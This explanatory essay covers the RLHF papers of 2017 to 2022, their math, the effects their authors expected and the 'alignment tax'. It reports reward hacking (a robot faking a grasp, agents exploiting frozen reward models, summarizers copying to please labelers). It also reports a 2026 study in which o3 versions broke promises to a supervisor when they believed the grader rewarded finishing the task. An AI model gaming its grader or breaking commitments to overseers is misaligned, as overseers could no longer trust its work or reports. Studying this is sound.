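# What the Human-Feedback Papers of 2017 to 2022 Said About Their Effects on AI Capability and Society

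## The method and the papers examined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Developers use RLHF for goals that are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a formula, such as a good summary, a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. By 2023 it was the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, including GPT-4, Claude and Bard, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023).

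Researchers at three AI laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, developed the method in a short series of papers between 2017 and 2022. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. In the same papers, the researchers said they expected the method to lead to more useful models, safer models, easier misuse and lost jobs. Readers can now compare those expectations with what happened.

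### How the method works

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize posts from Reddit, a discussion website. Their procedure is a good standard example. First, models write several summaries of a post, and paid workers called labelers compare two of them and choose the better one.

These papers relied on comparisons between outputs rather than grades. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Their labelers picked the best of four texts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a video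 game or a simulated robot and took three to five seconds over each pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from one prompt.

These judgments are noisy. In the summarization work, two researchers looking at the same pair agreed only 73% of the time. The second step therefore deals in probabilities. The researchers train a reward model, a network that takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. They link those numbers to human choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings. The probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is

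$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $4.48/(4.48+1.65)$, or about 73%. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) also equates a one-point gap in its reward model's scores with a 73% preference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a three-point gap gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

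The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their reward scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer, as does any other pair one point apart. A reward score therefore has no meaning on its own, and researchers have to choose where to set zero. Stiennon's team set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset.

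To fit the reward model, the researchers minimize a cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. With $y_w$ for the summary the labeler chose and $y_l$ for the one the labeler rejected, it is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeler picks A and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeler picks B. Training pushes the two scores further apart after a choice of A, and pushes them toward each other nearly three times as hard after a choice of B. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict the labelers' choices.

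The formula varies between papers. Christiano and colleagues add up the reward over every moment of a clip and assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so no predicted preference rises above 95%. Ziegler and colleagues extend the formula to a choice among four options, though their printed version lacks a necessary minus sign.

The third step trains the policy, meaning the model that does the writing. It usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, that is, further training to imitate human-written examples. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The score is not the whole reward, though. Stiennon and colleagues use

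$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is the KL penalty, so named because its average over the policy's own outputs is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the policy has become eight times as likely as the starting model to write a particular summary, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 8$, or about 0.2 points.

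The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output close to the text the reward model was trained on, since the scores are much less reliable elsewhere. Stiennon's team tested this by optimizing against an early reward model to varying degrees. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, labelers liked them less even as the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

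Ziegler and colleagues also write down the policy that would be ideal under this reward:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In theory, RLHF reweights what the starting model could already write. If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and differ by one point of reward, the ideal policy produces the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs stop well short of this ideal. Still, an answer that the starting model would almost never produce needs a very large reward to become common, so a good part of the gain should come from bringing out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

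Two later papers modify the method. Ouyang and colleagues added a term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x)]$ over ordinary pretraining text, which rewards the policy for still predicting such text well, because plain RLHF had lowered performance on some public benchmarks. Nakano and colleagues got their best results without reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 64 answers and kept the one with the highest reward score, a procedure called best-of-n or rejection sampling. Researchers can also repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs. The papers number the steps differently. Ouyang and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning as step one and include the collection of comparisons in step two.

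### The papers

Christiano and colleagues did not invent learning from human comparisons, and they credit a long line of earlier work. Their contribution was to make it cheap enough for deep reinforcement learning, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A year later came a research agenda, from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. OpenAI then moved the method to text and on to harder tasks. For one of these, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, broke whole novels into pieces that people could judge quickly. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, entered with Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In order of publication:

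| Year | Paper | Laboratory | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI and DeepMind | Atari games and simulated robots |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | DeepMind | A research agenda for reward modeling |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | OpenAI | Continuing a text in a given style; summarizing |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | OpenAI | Summarizing Reddit posts, then news articles |
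| 2021 | Wu and colleagues | OpenAI | Summarizing whole books |
| 2021 | Askell and colleagues | Anthropic | A general text assistant; models of human preference |
| 2021 | Nakano and colleagues | OpenAI | Answering questions with a web browser |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI | Following customers' written instructions (InstructGPT) |

Two assistants from 2022 complete the set: Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, by Bai and colleagues, and DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow.

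These papers build on one another and share several authors. Ouyang and colleagues describe the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers as earlier parts of their own research program, and they reused the reward model's loss and the KL penalty from the summarization work. Of the eight papers in the table, Paul Christiano is an author of five, Jan Leike of four (two from his time at DeepMind and two from OpenAI), and Dario Amodei of four (three from OpenAI and a later one from Anthropic). Because much of the group stayed the same while its models went from playing Atari to serving paying customers, the papers are unusually good material for seeing how the group's stated expectations changed.

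Other research falls outside this line of papers. For instance, Böhm and colleagues trained a summarizer on human ratings in 2019, at about the same time as Ziegler's team.

### Where the authors state effects, and which effects

Authors state their expectations in the abstract, introduction and discussion, and sometimes in a broader-impact statement, which describes the good and bad effects their research may have on society. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring these statements in 2020. The laboratory may also publish its own announcement, usually a blog post for a wider public.

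The papers discuss their effects on capability and society in several places, so reading only the broader-impact statements would miss relevant claims. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) says in its abstract and introduction that learning goals from people could extend the reach of machine learning and ease worries about misaligned systems. "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022) has a broader-impacts section, but it discusses whether developers will adopt aligned models earlier, in the results and the lessons for alignment research. Where a statement appears also affects how much weight it deserves, since a risk raised unprompted in an introduction is better evidence of the authors' priorities than one listed because a conference asked for it.

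The effects fall into five kinds. The first, usefulness, covers gains in what models can do and in how well they serve the people using them. A paper can report one of these gains without the other. Labelers much preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, even though it did worse on some standard tests. Askell and colleagues go further than most in granting that their comparisons of training methods might help others improve AI capabilities without regard for safety.

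In these papers, safety mostly means that a system does what its designers or users intend. Stiennon and colleagues expect mistakes to become harder to spot and more serious as systems grow more capable, and offer their techniques as a step toward reducing that risk. The same measurement can often support claims about both usefulness and safety. For example, a model that makes up fewer facts is both a better product and a safer one.

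A technique that makes a model follow anyone's wishes more closely can be misused, because it also works for people who want to do harm. Stiennon's team mentions models trained to manipulate beliefs, and Askell's team mentions misinformation, censorship and oppression.

The fourth kind, distribution, covers jobs, access and whose preferences count. Stiennon and colleagues warn of significant job loss. Ouyang and colleagues discuss who should be able to use such models, and note that keeping them behind a company's interface allows monitoring but centralizes power. Whether or not a paper discusses whose preferences count, the reward model can learn only from the people who made the comparisons and the instructions they had.

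The last topic is competition, which has two meanings here. One is competition between methods, or whether aligned training can match other kinds of training in cost and performance. Leike and colleagues make this a requirement under the heading "Economical", because developers have a reason to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more or perform worse. Ouyang and colleagues make the same point with the term "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance that comes with aligning a model, and warn that a technique with a high tax might go unused.

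Competition between developers is rivalry among companies or laboratories over products, investment and speed. An author who wrote that RLHF would make chatbots profitable, and so draw money into a race to build stronger ones, would be acknowledging this kind of effect. The word "competitive" in these papers usually refers to performance, not to rivalry between companies. Nakano and colleagues call their results "competitive with humans", and Wu and colleagues report "competitive results" on a question-answering benchmark. Better performance can still increase that rivalry, to the detriment of safety, because the better RLHF does against other training methods, the more attractive the resulting products become and the more reason rival firms have to hurry.

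It is easy to claim wrongly that a paper never mentions such rivalry, or anything else. Checking requires a search of the full text and appendices for more than one word, since authors may write of "incentives" or "adoption" where a later reader would look for "race". A paper that mentions a topic briefly or sets it aside has still acknowledged it. Wu and colleagues treat misuse and job loss in a single sentence and refer readers to the summarization paper for the rest. Leike and colleagues raise the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, call its importance obvious, and put it outside their scope. When a full search finds nothing, it shows only what the authors left out of the paper, not what they thought privately or said to each other at work.

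## Games, robots and a research agenda, 2017 to 2018

Before 2017, reinforcement learning had its best results on tasks where a program could calculate the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without access to the reward. The agents had to infer the goal from people's choices between pairs of short clips. Contractors made most of those choices, guided by a one- or two-sentence description of each task and an instruction to pick the clip in which "better things happen". The team collected 700 comparisons for each robot, or somewhat under an hour of human time, and 5,500 for each game, or about five hours.

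With 700 human comparisons, the robots came close to agents trained on the true reward. In other runs, a program answered each query using the true reward, which remained hidden from the robots. With 1,400 of these simulated answers, the robots did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that this may be because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually comes just before success, which makes a task easier to learn.

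Results on the Atari games were more mixed. Agents trained on simulated answers came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. On Q*bert, the agent that learned from people could not clear the first level. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the agent that learned from them beat the one that learned from the score. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence on its own.

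The team then tried goals for which no score existed. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro driver learned from about 1,300 to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them. These results are the best evidence of what the method adds, since ordinary reinforcement learning has no score to maximize in these tasks. They are also the least formal in the paper, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and offer videos instead of scores.

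### Reach first, then safety

In their opening paragraph, Christiano and colleagues write that many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and that overcoming this "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They turn to safety in the next paragraph, using the example of a robot that is supposed to clean a table or scramble an egg. If an engineer writes a simple reward for such a job, the robot will often maximize the reward without doing what the engineer wanted. The researchers trace recent worries about misaligned AI to this difficulty, and they call communicating our actual objectives to agents "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

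Both benefits come from letting people communicate goals that they cannot write down. The agent can then do a new kind of work, and it is also less likely to pursue the wrong goal. Nobody could use the paper's safety results without also making the agent more capable.

A person could in principle reward an agent directly, moment by moment, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people can practically watch. A reward model can supply the rewards instead. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that this cuts the human share of the interaction by a factor of about a thousand.

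That factor depends on what one counts. An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, and each comparison showed the labeler two clips of 25 steps, so people saw

$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%$$

of the play. This fits the "less than 1%" in the paper's abstract, and it is a saving of about 180 times. If one instead counts each comparison as a single judgment, set against a judgment at every step, the saving is about 9,000 times. In the abstract of the conference version, Christiano and colleagues put the share of interactions with feedback at about 0.1%, which would match the thousandfold figure.

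A footnote in the paper gives the costs in dollars. A day's training on a rented machine cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which comes to about $36 at the US minimum wage. The paper concludes that further savings on feedback already bring diminishing returns. The figures support this, at least for Atari. The method had already reduced the feedback needed by a factor of hundreds or thousands, while free labels would have cut the cost of a run only from $61 to $25, a factor of about 2.4.

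Christiano and colleagues end by hoping that, in the long run, learning a task from human preferences will be no harder than learning it from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems can work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". The relative difficulty matters because people will presumably train systems on low-complexity goals if that is easier.

The paper does not discuss misuse, lost jobs or rival developers, either in the main text or in the appendices. It mentions human labor as a cost of training and in the acknowledgments, which thank several contractors by name. The subject matter partly explains these omissions, since training a simulated hopper does not put anyone out of work, and NeurIPS did not yet ask for impact statements. But the paper does describe long-term benefits, so it did not omit these topics simply because they were distant.

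### Two announcements and a follow-up

The two laboratories announced the work a day apart, and both announcements stress safety more than the paper does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reverses the paper's order of benefits. It begins by describing the removal of hand-written goals as a step toward safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behavior, and it ends by inviting readers to join the company's safety team. The paper's order therefore probably reflects its audience of machine-learning researchers at least as much as its authors' priorities.

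According to OpenAI's post, staff spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained with under an hour of human feedback. While the feedback was being collected, the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The failure was small, but the agent had learned to satisfy the person watching without doing the task, and a reward model trained on that person's judgments can't distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one.

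*Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), opens more broadly, with AI helping on climate change and healthcare. It then says that laboratories should do safety research openly and together, so that good practice spreads as widely as possible. This call for cooperation is the closest either announcement comes to discussing relations between developers.

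The post states one limit more openly than the paper does. People still had to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and the DeepMind researchers write that this number must fall before the method can work on real-world problems. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim of diminishing returns, but both can be true if that claim covers only tasks like Atari, where anyone can judge a clip in a few seconds.

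The post is less precise about who gave the feedback. According to the post, as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert can be enough to teach an agent new behaviors, such as backflips. According to the paper, the authors gave the feedback for the backflip themselves. The most famous demonstration is therefore not evidence that non-experts can teach an agent, but the standard robot tasks are, since contractors trained agents on several of them in about 30 minutes.

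In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to get more from each hour of human time. A person comparing clips conveys only a few hundred bits of information an hour. The team therefore had an expert play each game first, trained the agent to imitate the expert, and then improved it with comparisons. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a long way before it earns any reward, comparisons alone produced no progress.

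With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and it played Pong and Enduro better than humans. But most of these runs used simulated answers. Feedback from real people produced worse results in several games, partly because they tried to encourage promising exploration and ended up trapping the agent in repetitive behavior.

In the most important experiment for safety, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their real score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case in Pong, where an agent with feedback only from the start of training learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. When people kept giving feedback during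 training, they could mark such tricks as bad once they appeared, and Ibarz's team found no lasting reward hacking. It follows that human feedback is an ongoing expense, because optimizing hard against labels collected only once leads to worse behavior.

Ibarz and colleagues do not discuss effects on society. Their opening sentence is about solving complex real-world problems, but the rest of the paper is about the games.

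### The requirement that alignment be economical

By contrast, the research agenda of Leike and colleagues contains no new experiments and discusses at length where the method should lead. They define the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and propose to solve it with the method of the Atari paper, which they call reward modeling.

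"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" (2018) looks beyond Atari to tasks such as ordering food, answering emails, software engineering and running a business. It says reinforcement learning is general enough to describe "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer". Doing those tasks is much harder than describing them, and requires algorithms that learn complex tasks as intended when nobody can write the reward. The paper expects alignment research to supply these algorithms. An agent that does not do what its user wants is often unsellable as well as unsafe, and the paper's outlook suggests that alignment research, like research on making computer vision robust, could be key to "getting ahead of future bottlenecks to the deployment of ML systems".

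The plan assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. If so, users can train agents to do tasks they could not do themselves. For tasks where even judging is too hard, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user judge. A user training an agent to write fantasy novels would get help from other agents that summarize the plot, check the grammar and track the characters. The paper compares this arrangement to a company in which the user instructs the chief executive and each manager evaluates only their direct reports. It leaves open whether mistakes at one level would grow at the next. If the scheme works, it would produce aligned agents that outperform humans, so the safety proposal is also a proposal for much stronger AI.

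The authors want three things from any solution: it should be scalable, economical and pragmatic. The economical requirement is there to "defuse incentives for the creation of unaligned agents". They give the idea a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Developers choose between training methods partly by what they cost and how well the resulting agents perform.
2. If aligned agents cost more or perform worse, some developers will have a reason to build unaligned ones.
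3. Unaligned agents are the danger, so alignment research should try to remove that reason.
4. Aligned training therefore has to match the alternatives on both cost and performance.

Taken literally, this requires only that an aligned agent perform as well as its unaligned rival, which would add nothing to what AI can do. But that standard is useful only where there is a decent rival. For most of the tasks on the paper's list, nobody has a reward function, and the available substitutes are bad. One of the paper's examples is BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, which tracks quality poorly and gives degenerate results when a system optimizes it directly. On tasks like these, a method that lets people train for what they actually want makes new things possible. The argument for safety also depends on this gain in capability, because developers will adopt the method only if it gives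 them useful agents.

The argument is reasonable but has some gaps. The paper offers no evidence about how developers choose, although the first step is hard to doubt. A bigger problem is that the requirement covers only training. The paper later lists ways to establish that an agent deserves trust, including testing, interpretability (working out what a network is computing) and formal proofs. These all take time and money, and a developer in a hurry can skip them however little the aligned training cost. The argument also compares methods at a fixed moment, which leaves out the possibility that a method that makes agents both safer and more useful will attract more money and developers, leaving less time for the problems it does not solve. Critics pressed that objection after ChatGPT, and Christiano answered them in 2023.

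On Atari games that already had a score, human feedback raised the cost of a run from $25 to $61 and usually lowered performance, so by this rough comparison it failed the requirement on both cost and performance. On the simulated robots, its performance was close to parity. For the backflip, it outperformed OpenAI's hand-written reward. These results are roughly what one would expect if the method is worthwhile only for goals that are hard to write down. Later papers measured the downsides of aligning language models, with mixed results.

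Leike and colleagues also use the requirement to choose between approaches to alignment. An agent that imitates a well-behaved human should be well-behaved too, but they think imitation is "unlikely to be competitive" in the longer term. It needs expert demonstrations, misses thinking that doesn't show in a person's actions, and can do little better than the person it copies. The superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro support the last point. They think a model trained to copy an expert's reasoning step by step might be easier to understand and trust than one trained with their own scheme, but they rate this approach lower because it might not be economically competitive.

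"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" allows that imitation could be a stepping stone, with imitators working as research assistants on alignment. Imitation turned out to have a larger role, since most of the language models in the later papers went through supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, before any training on a reward model.

The paper mentions rivalry between developers once, briefly. It calls for laboratories to be able to produce safety certificates, meaning evidence that would persuade an outside party to trust a system, such as a score on a secret test or a proof that a computer can check. It says such certificates could "defuse competition", as well as demonstrate responsible development and compliance with regulations. It doesn't explain how they would defuse competition, but presumably a company that can verify its rival's precautions has less reason to drop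 its own. The remark shows that in 2018 some of the people developing the method saw competition as a safety problem, though the paper does not discuss whether the method itself might intensify it.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" sets aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine the preferences of different people, and when an agent should disobey. It considers one agent with one user, and holds that the approach works under any ethical or legal framework, given enough feedback. This simplifies the research, but it also means that an agent that faithfully helps its user commit fraud counts as aligned. The question of disobedience is the closest the paper comes to addressing misuse. It also doesn't discuss what would happen to the people who now answer emails and write software if agents did that work.

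### Where the requirement and the "alignment tax" came from

Christiano had already set out much the same requirement in February 2017, four months before the Atari paper, in an essay that Leike and colleagues cite. He asked for alignment methods that are secure, competitive and scalable. He used "competitive" to mean that an aligned system should be about as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. More exactly, the share of resources that goes to alignment should fall toward zero as systems become more powerful. For example, a $36 bill for Atari labels is 59% of the cost of a $61 run, but if the same labels were enough for a run with $1,000 of computing, they would be about 3% of its cost.

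Christiano's reasons were largely about competition. He argued that a developer cannot alone adopt an alignment method that makes its systems less efficient, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. A country that held back its AI industry for safety could be overtaken by a less careful one. Regulation and international agreement might prevent this, but such agreements are harder to reach when alignment sacrifices more efficiency, so researchers should reduce that loss. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he added that if handing work to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, people who are uneasy about the results have no good way to opt out, and it may be very hard to coordinate everyone to hold back.

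Leike and colleagues kept Christiano's requirement on cost but reduced the reasoning behind it to a phrase about incentives. They also replaced his requirement that methods be secure, meaning that they should hold up even in the worst case, with a requirement that they be pragmatic. They aimed for a "minimal viable product" and enough trust to say that new systems are more aligned than current ones. This made the safety standard easier to meet, while the cost standard stayed about as strict as before. The easier safety standard was probably the only workable choice for people who wanted to run experiments soon, since nobody could show that a neural network was secure in Christiano's sense.

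The phrase "alignment tax" came later. The earliest use Wiktionary records is from a 2019 talk by Christiano at the Effective Altruism Global conference. He described the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He posted the slides that October in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), and in a comment below them the researcher Rohin Shah glossed the term as "extra technical cost for safety". Someone may well have used the phrase earlier, since Wiktionary records only the earliest use its editors have found.

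Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky's entry on the explanatory site Arbital, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, does not use the word "tax". It compares a careful project with one that cuts every corner, both with the same ideas and computing power. He claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least four and a half years if the reckless project took three, and at least twelve if the reckless project took ten. He supports this with examples from other kinds of engineering. By his account, NASA has written nearly bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and most of the expense of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These analogies make some delay likely, but they don't show how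 long it would be for AI.

EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the same movement, dates Yudkowsky's page to 22 February 2017, about two weeks after Christiano's essay. So when the Atari paper appeared in June, these researchers were already discussing the worry that safety would lose out on speed or price.

The entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong says that, in the worst case, a system loses all of its performance when it is aligned, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit at all. In less extreme cases, it says, following Christiano, companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Leike and colleagues' economical requirement calls for reducing the tax, ideally to zero, which would require much less of companies and governments.

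These writers measured different things. Yudkowsky counted years of development, Leike and colleagues considered training cost and agent performance, and Christiano, in 2019, considered the competence given up. In 2021 and 2022, Askell's team at Anthropic and Ouyang's team at OpenAI used the phrase mainly for performance lost on benchmarks, which is much easier to measure than the delay Yudkowsky had worried about.

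## The first language-model paper, 2019

Most of the office tasks in Leike and colleagues' agenda, such as answering emails, involve language, but the earlier papers had used human feedback only on games and simulated robots. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human feedback to train a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They wanted a method for language tasks that have too few human-written examples to imitate, and where any score a program can calculate is a poor measure of what people want.

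### Style from 5,000 comparisons

The first two tasks were about style. The model read a short excerpt from a book and continued it for a sentence or so. Labelers from Scale AI then picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task, and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. In one excerpt, characters walk up to the counter of a police station. In the untuned model's continuation, one of them asks to speak to an officer. In a continuation from the tuned model, the constable waves them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

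With 5,000 comparisons for each style, labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Another 15,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The team also trained a model to score well on a program that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that human feedback is worth paying for, since the review classifier is the sort of substitute developers would otherwise use.

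Labelers judged only style, so the KL penalty had to keep the text sensible. Without it, a smaller model trained on the review classifier's scores wrote phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### Summaries by copying

Summaries were harder. The team used up to 60,000 comparisons to train models on news articles and Reddit posts, and called the results "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on news and 71% on Reddit. They copied selectively, and almost always skipped an opening such as "hi" or "so". But the untuned model skipped these too, so human feedback may not be the reason.

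Labelers preferred the trained model's copied summaries over the human-written reference summaries 84% of the time on news and 96% on Reddit. But they preferred the first three sentences of the article or post, unchanged, over the model's summaries 60% of the time on news and 55% on Reddit.

Ziegler and colleagues explain this in two ways. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize invented information and did not mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any tuning, and its copies were accurate, so labelers picked them and training made them more common. The authors checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy, and the most accurate model was also the one that copied most:

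| Model | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit | Sentences not in the source, news | Sentences not in the source, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 92% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 84% | 97% |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 70% | 94% |
| Human feedback only | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 2.5% | 29% |

Accuracy can't fully explain why labelers rejected the reference summaries. In its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI disagrees with the labelers and says it found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Its second explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast, and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". OpenAI concludes that what the labelers evaluated did not match "the notion of quality we wanted our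 model to learn".

Shortened articles may also have contributed. The team cut long articles to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and tidied the cut for the labelers. A reference summary of the full article could therefore mention facts missing from the labeler's copy, and the instructions counted such facts as errors. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

Poor quality control let the problem go unnoticed. For the main summarization runs, people labeled the model's latest outputs while training continued, and Scale had about half an hour to return each judgment. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of that worker's choices had already trained the reward model. According to a table in the appendix, when choosing among four Reddit summaries, two authors agreed 61% of the time, but an author and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. More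 labels did not reliably help. On Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they work. A high approval rate from those labelers then shows only that training taught the model to please them. This also applies to the 88% and 86%, though happiness is much easier to judge at a glance than the quality of a summary. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in large batches between training runs, which would leave time to check them, and the larger summarization study of 2020 did this.

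### From labelers' shortcuts to pleasing the grader

The copying models exploited their labelers' habits, but nothing suggests that GPT-2 knew labelers existed. It copied because training had rewarded copying. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more worrying behavior they call reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them even when users or developers want something else.

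Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research used saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

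According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% if they said the grader wanted honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided with the grader more on matters of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

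This supports the 2019 warning that a model trained for approval may learn to pursue the approval itself, but it does not test RLHF. The grader in the invented documents was an automatic program that scores code, and the evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run. The remedy is also different. Clearer instructions and closer checks can stop labelers from rewarding copies, but better grading alone can't distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only because it expects honesty to score well, since both behave the same way while someone is grading them.

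### The reversed reward

In their section on challenges, Ziegler and colleagues describe an accident during the sentiment work. While someone was reorganizing the code, an error flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favored whatever the reward model scored lowest. By itself, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The authors don't write out the resulting formula, but their account implies that the policy was in effect maximizing

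$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the model it started from. The first term rewarded the worst text the reward model could recognize, and the second kept that text fluent.

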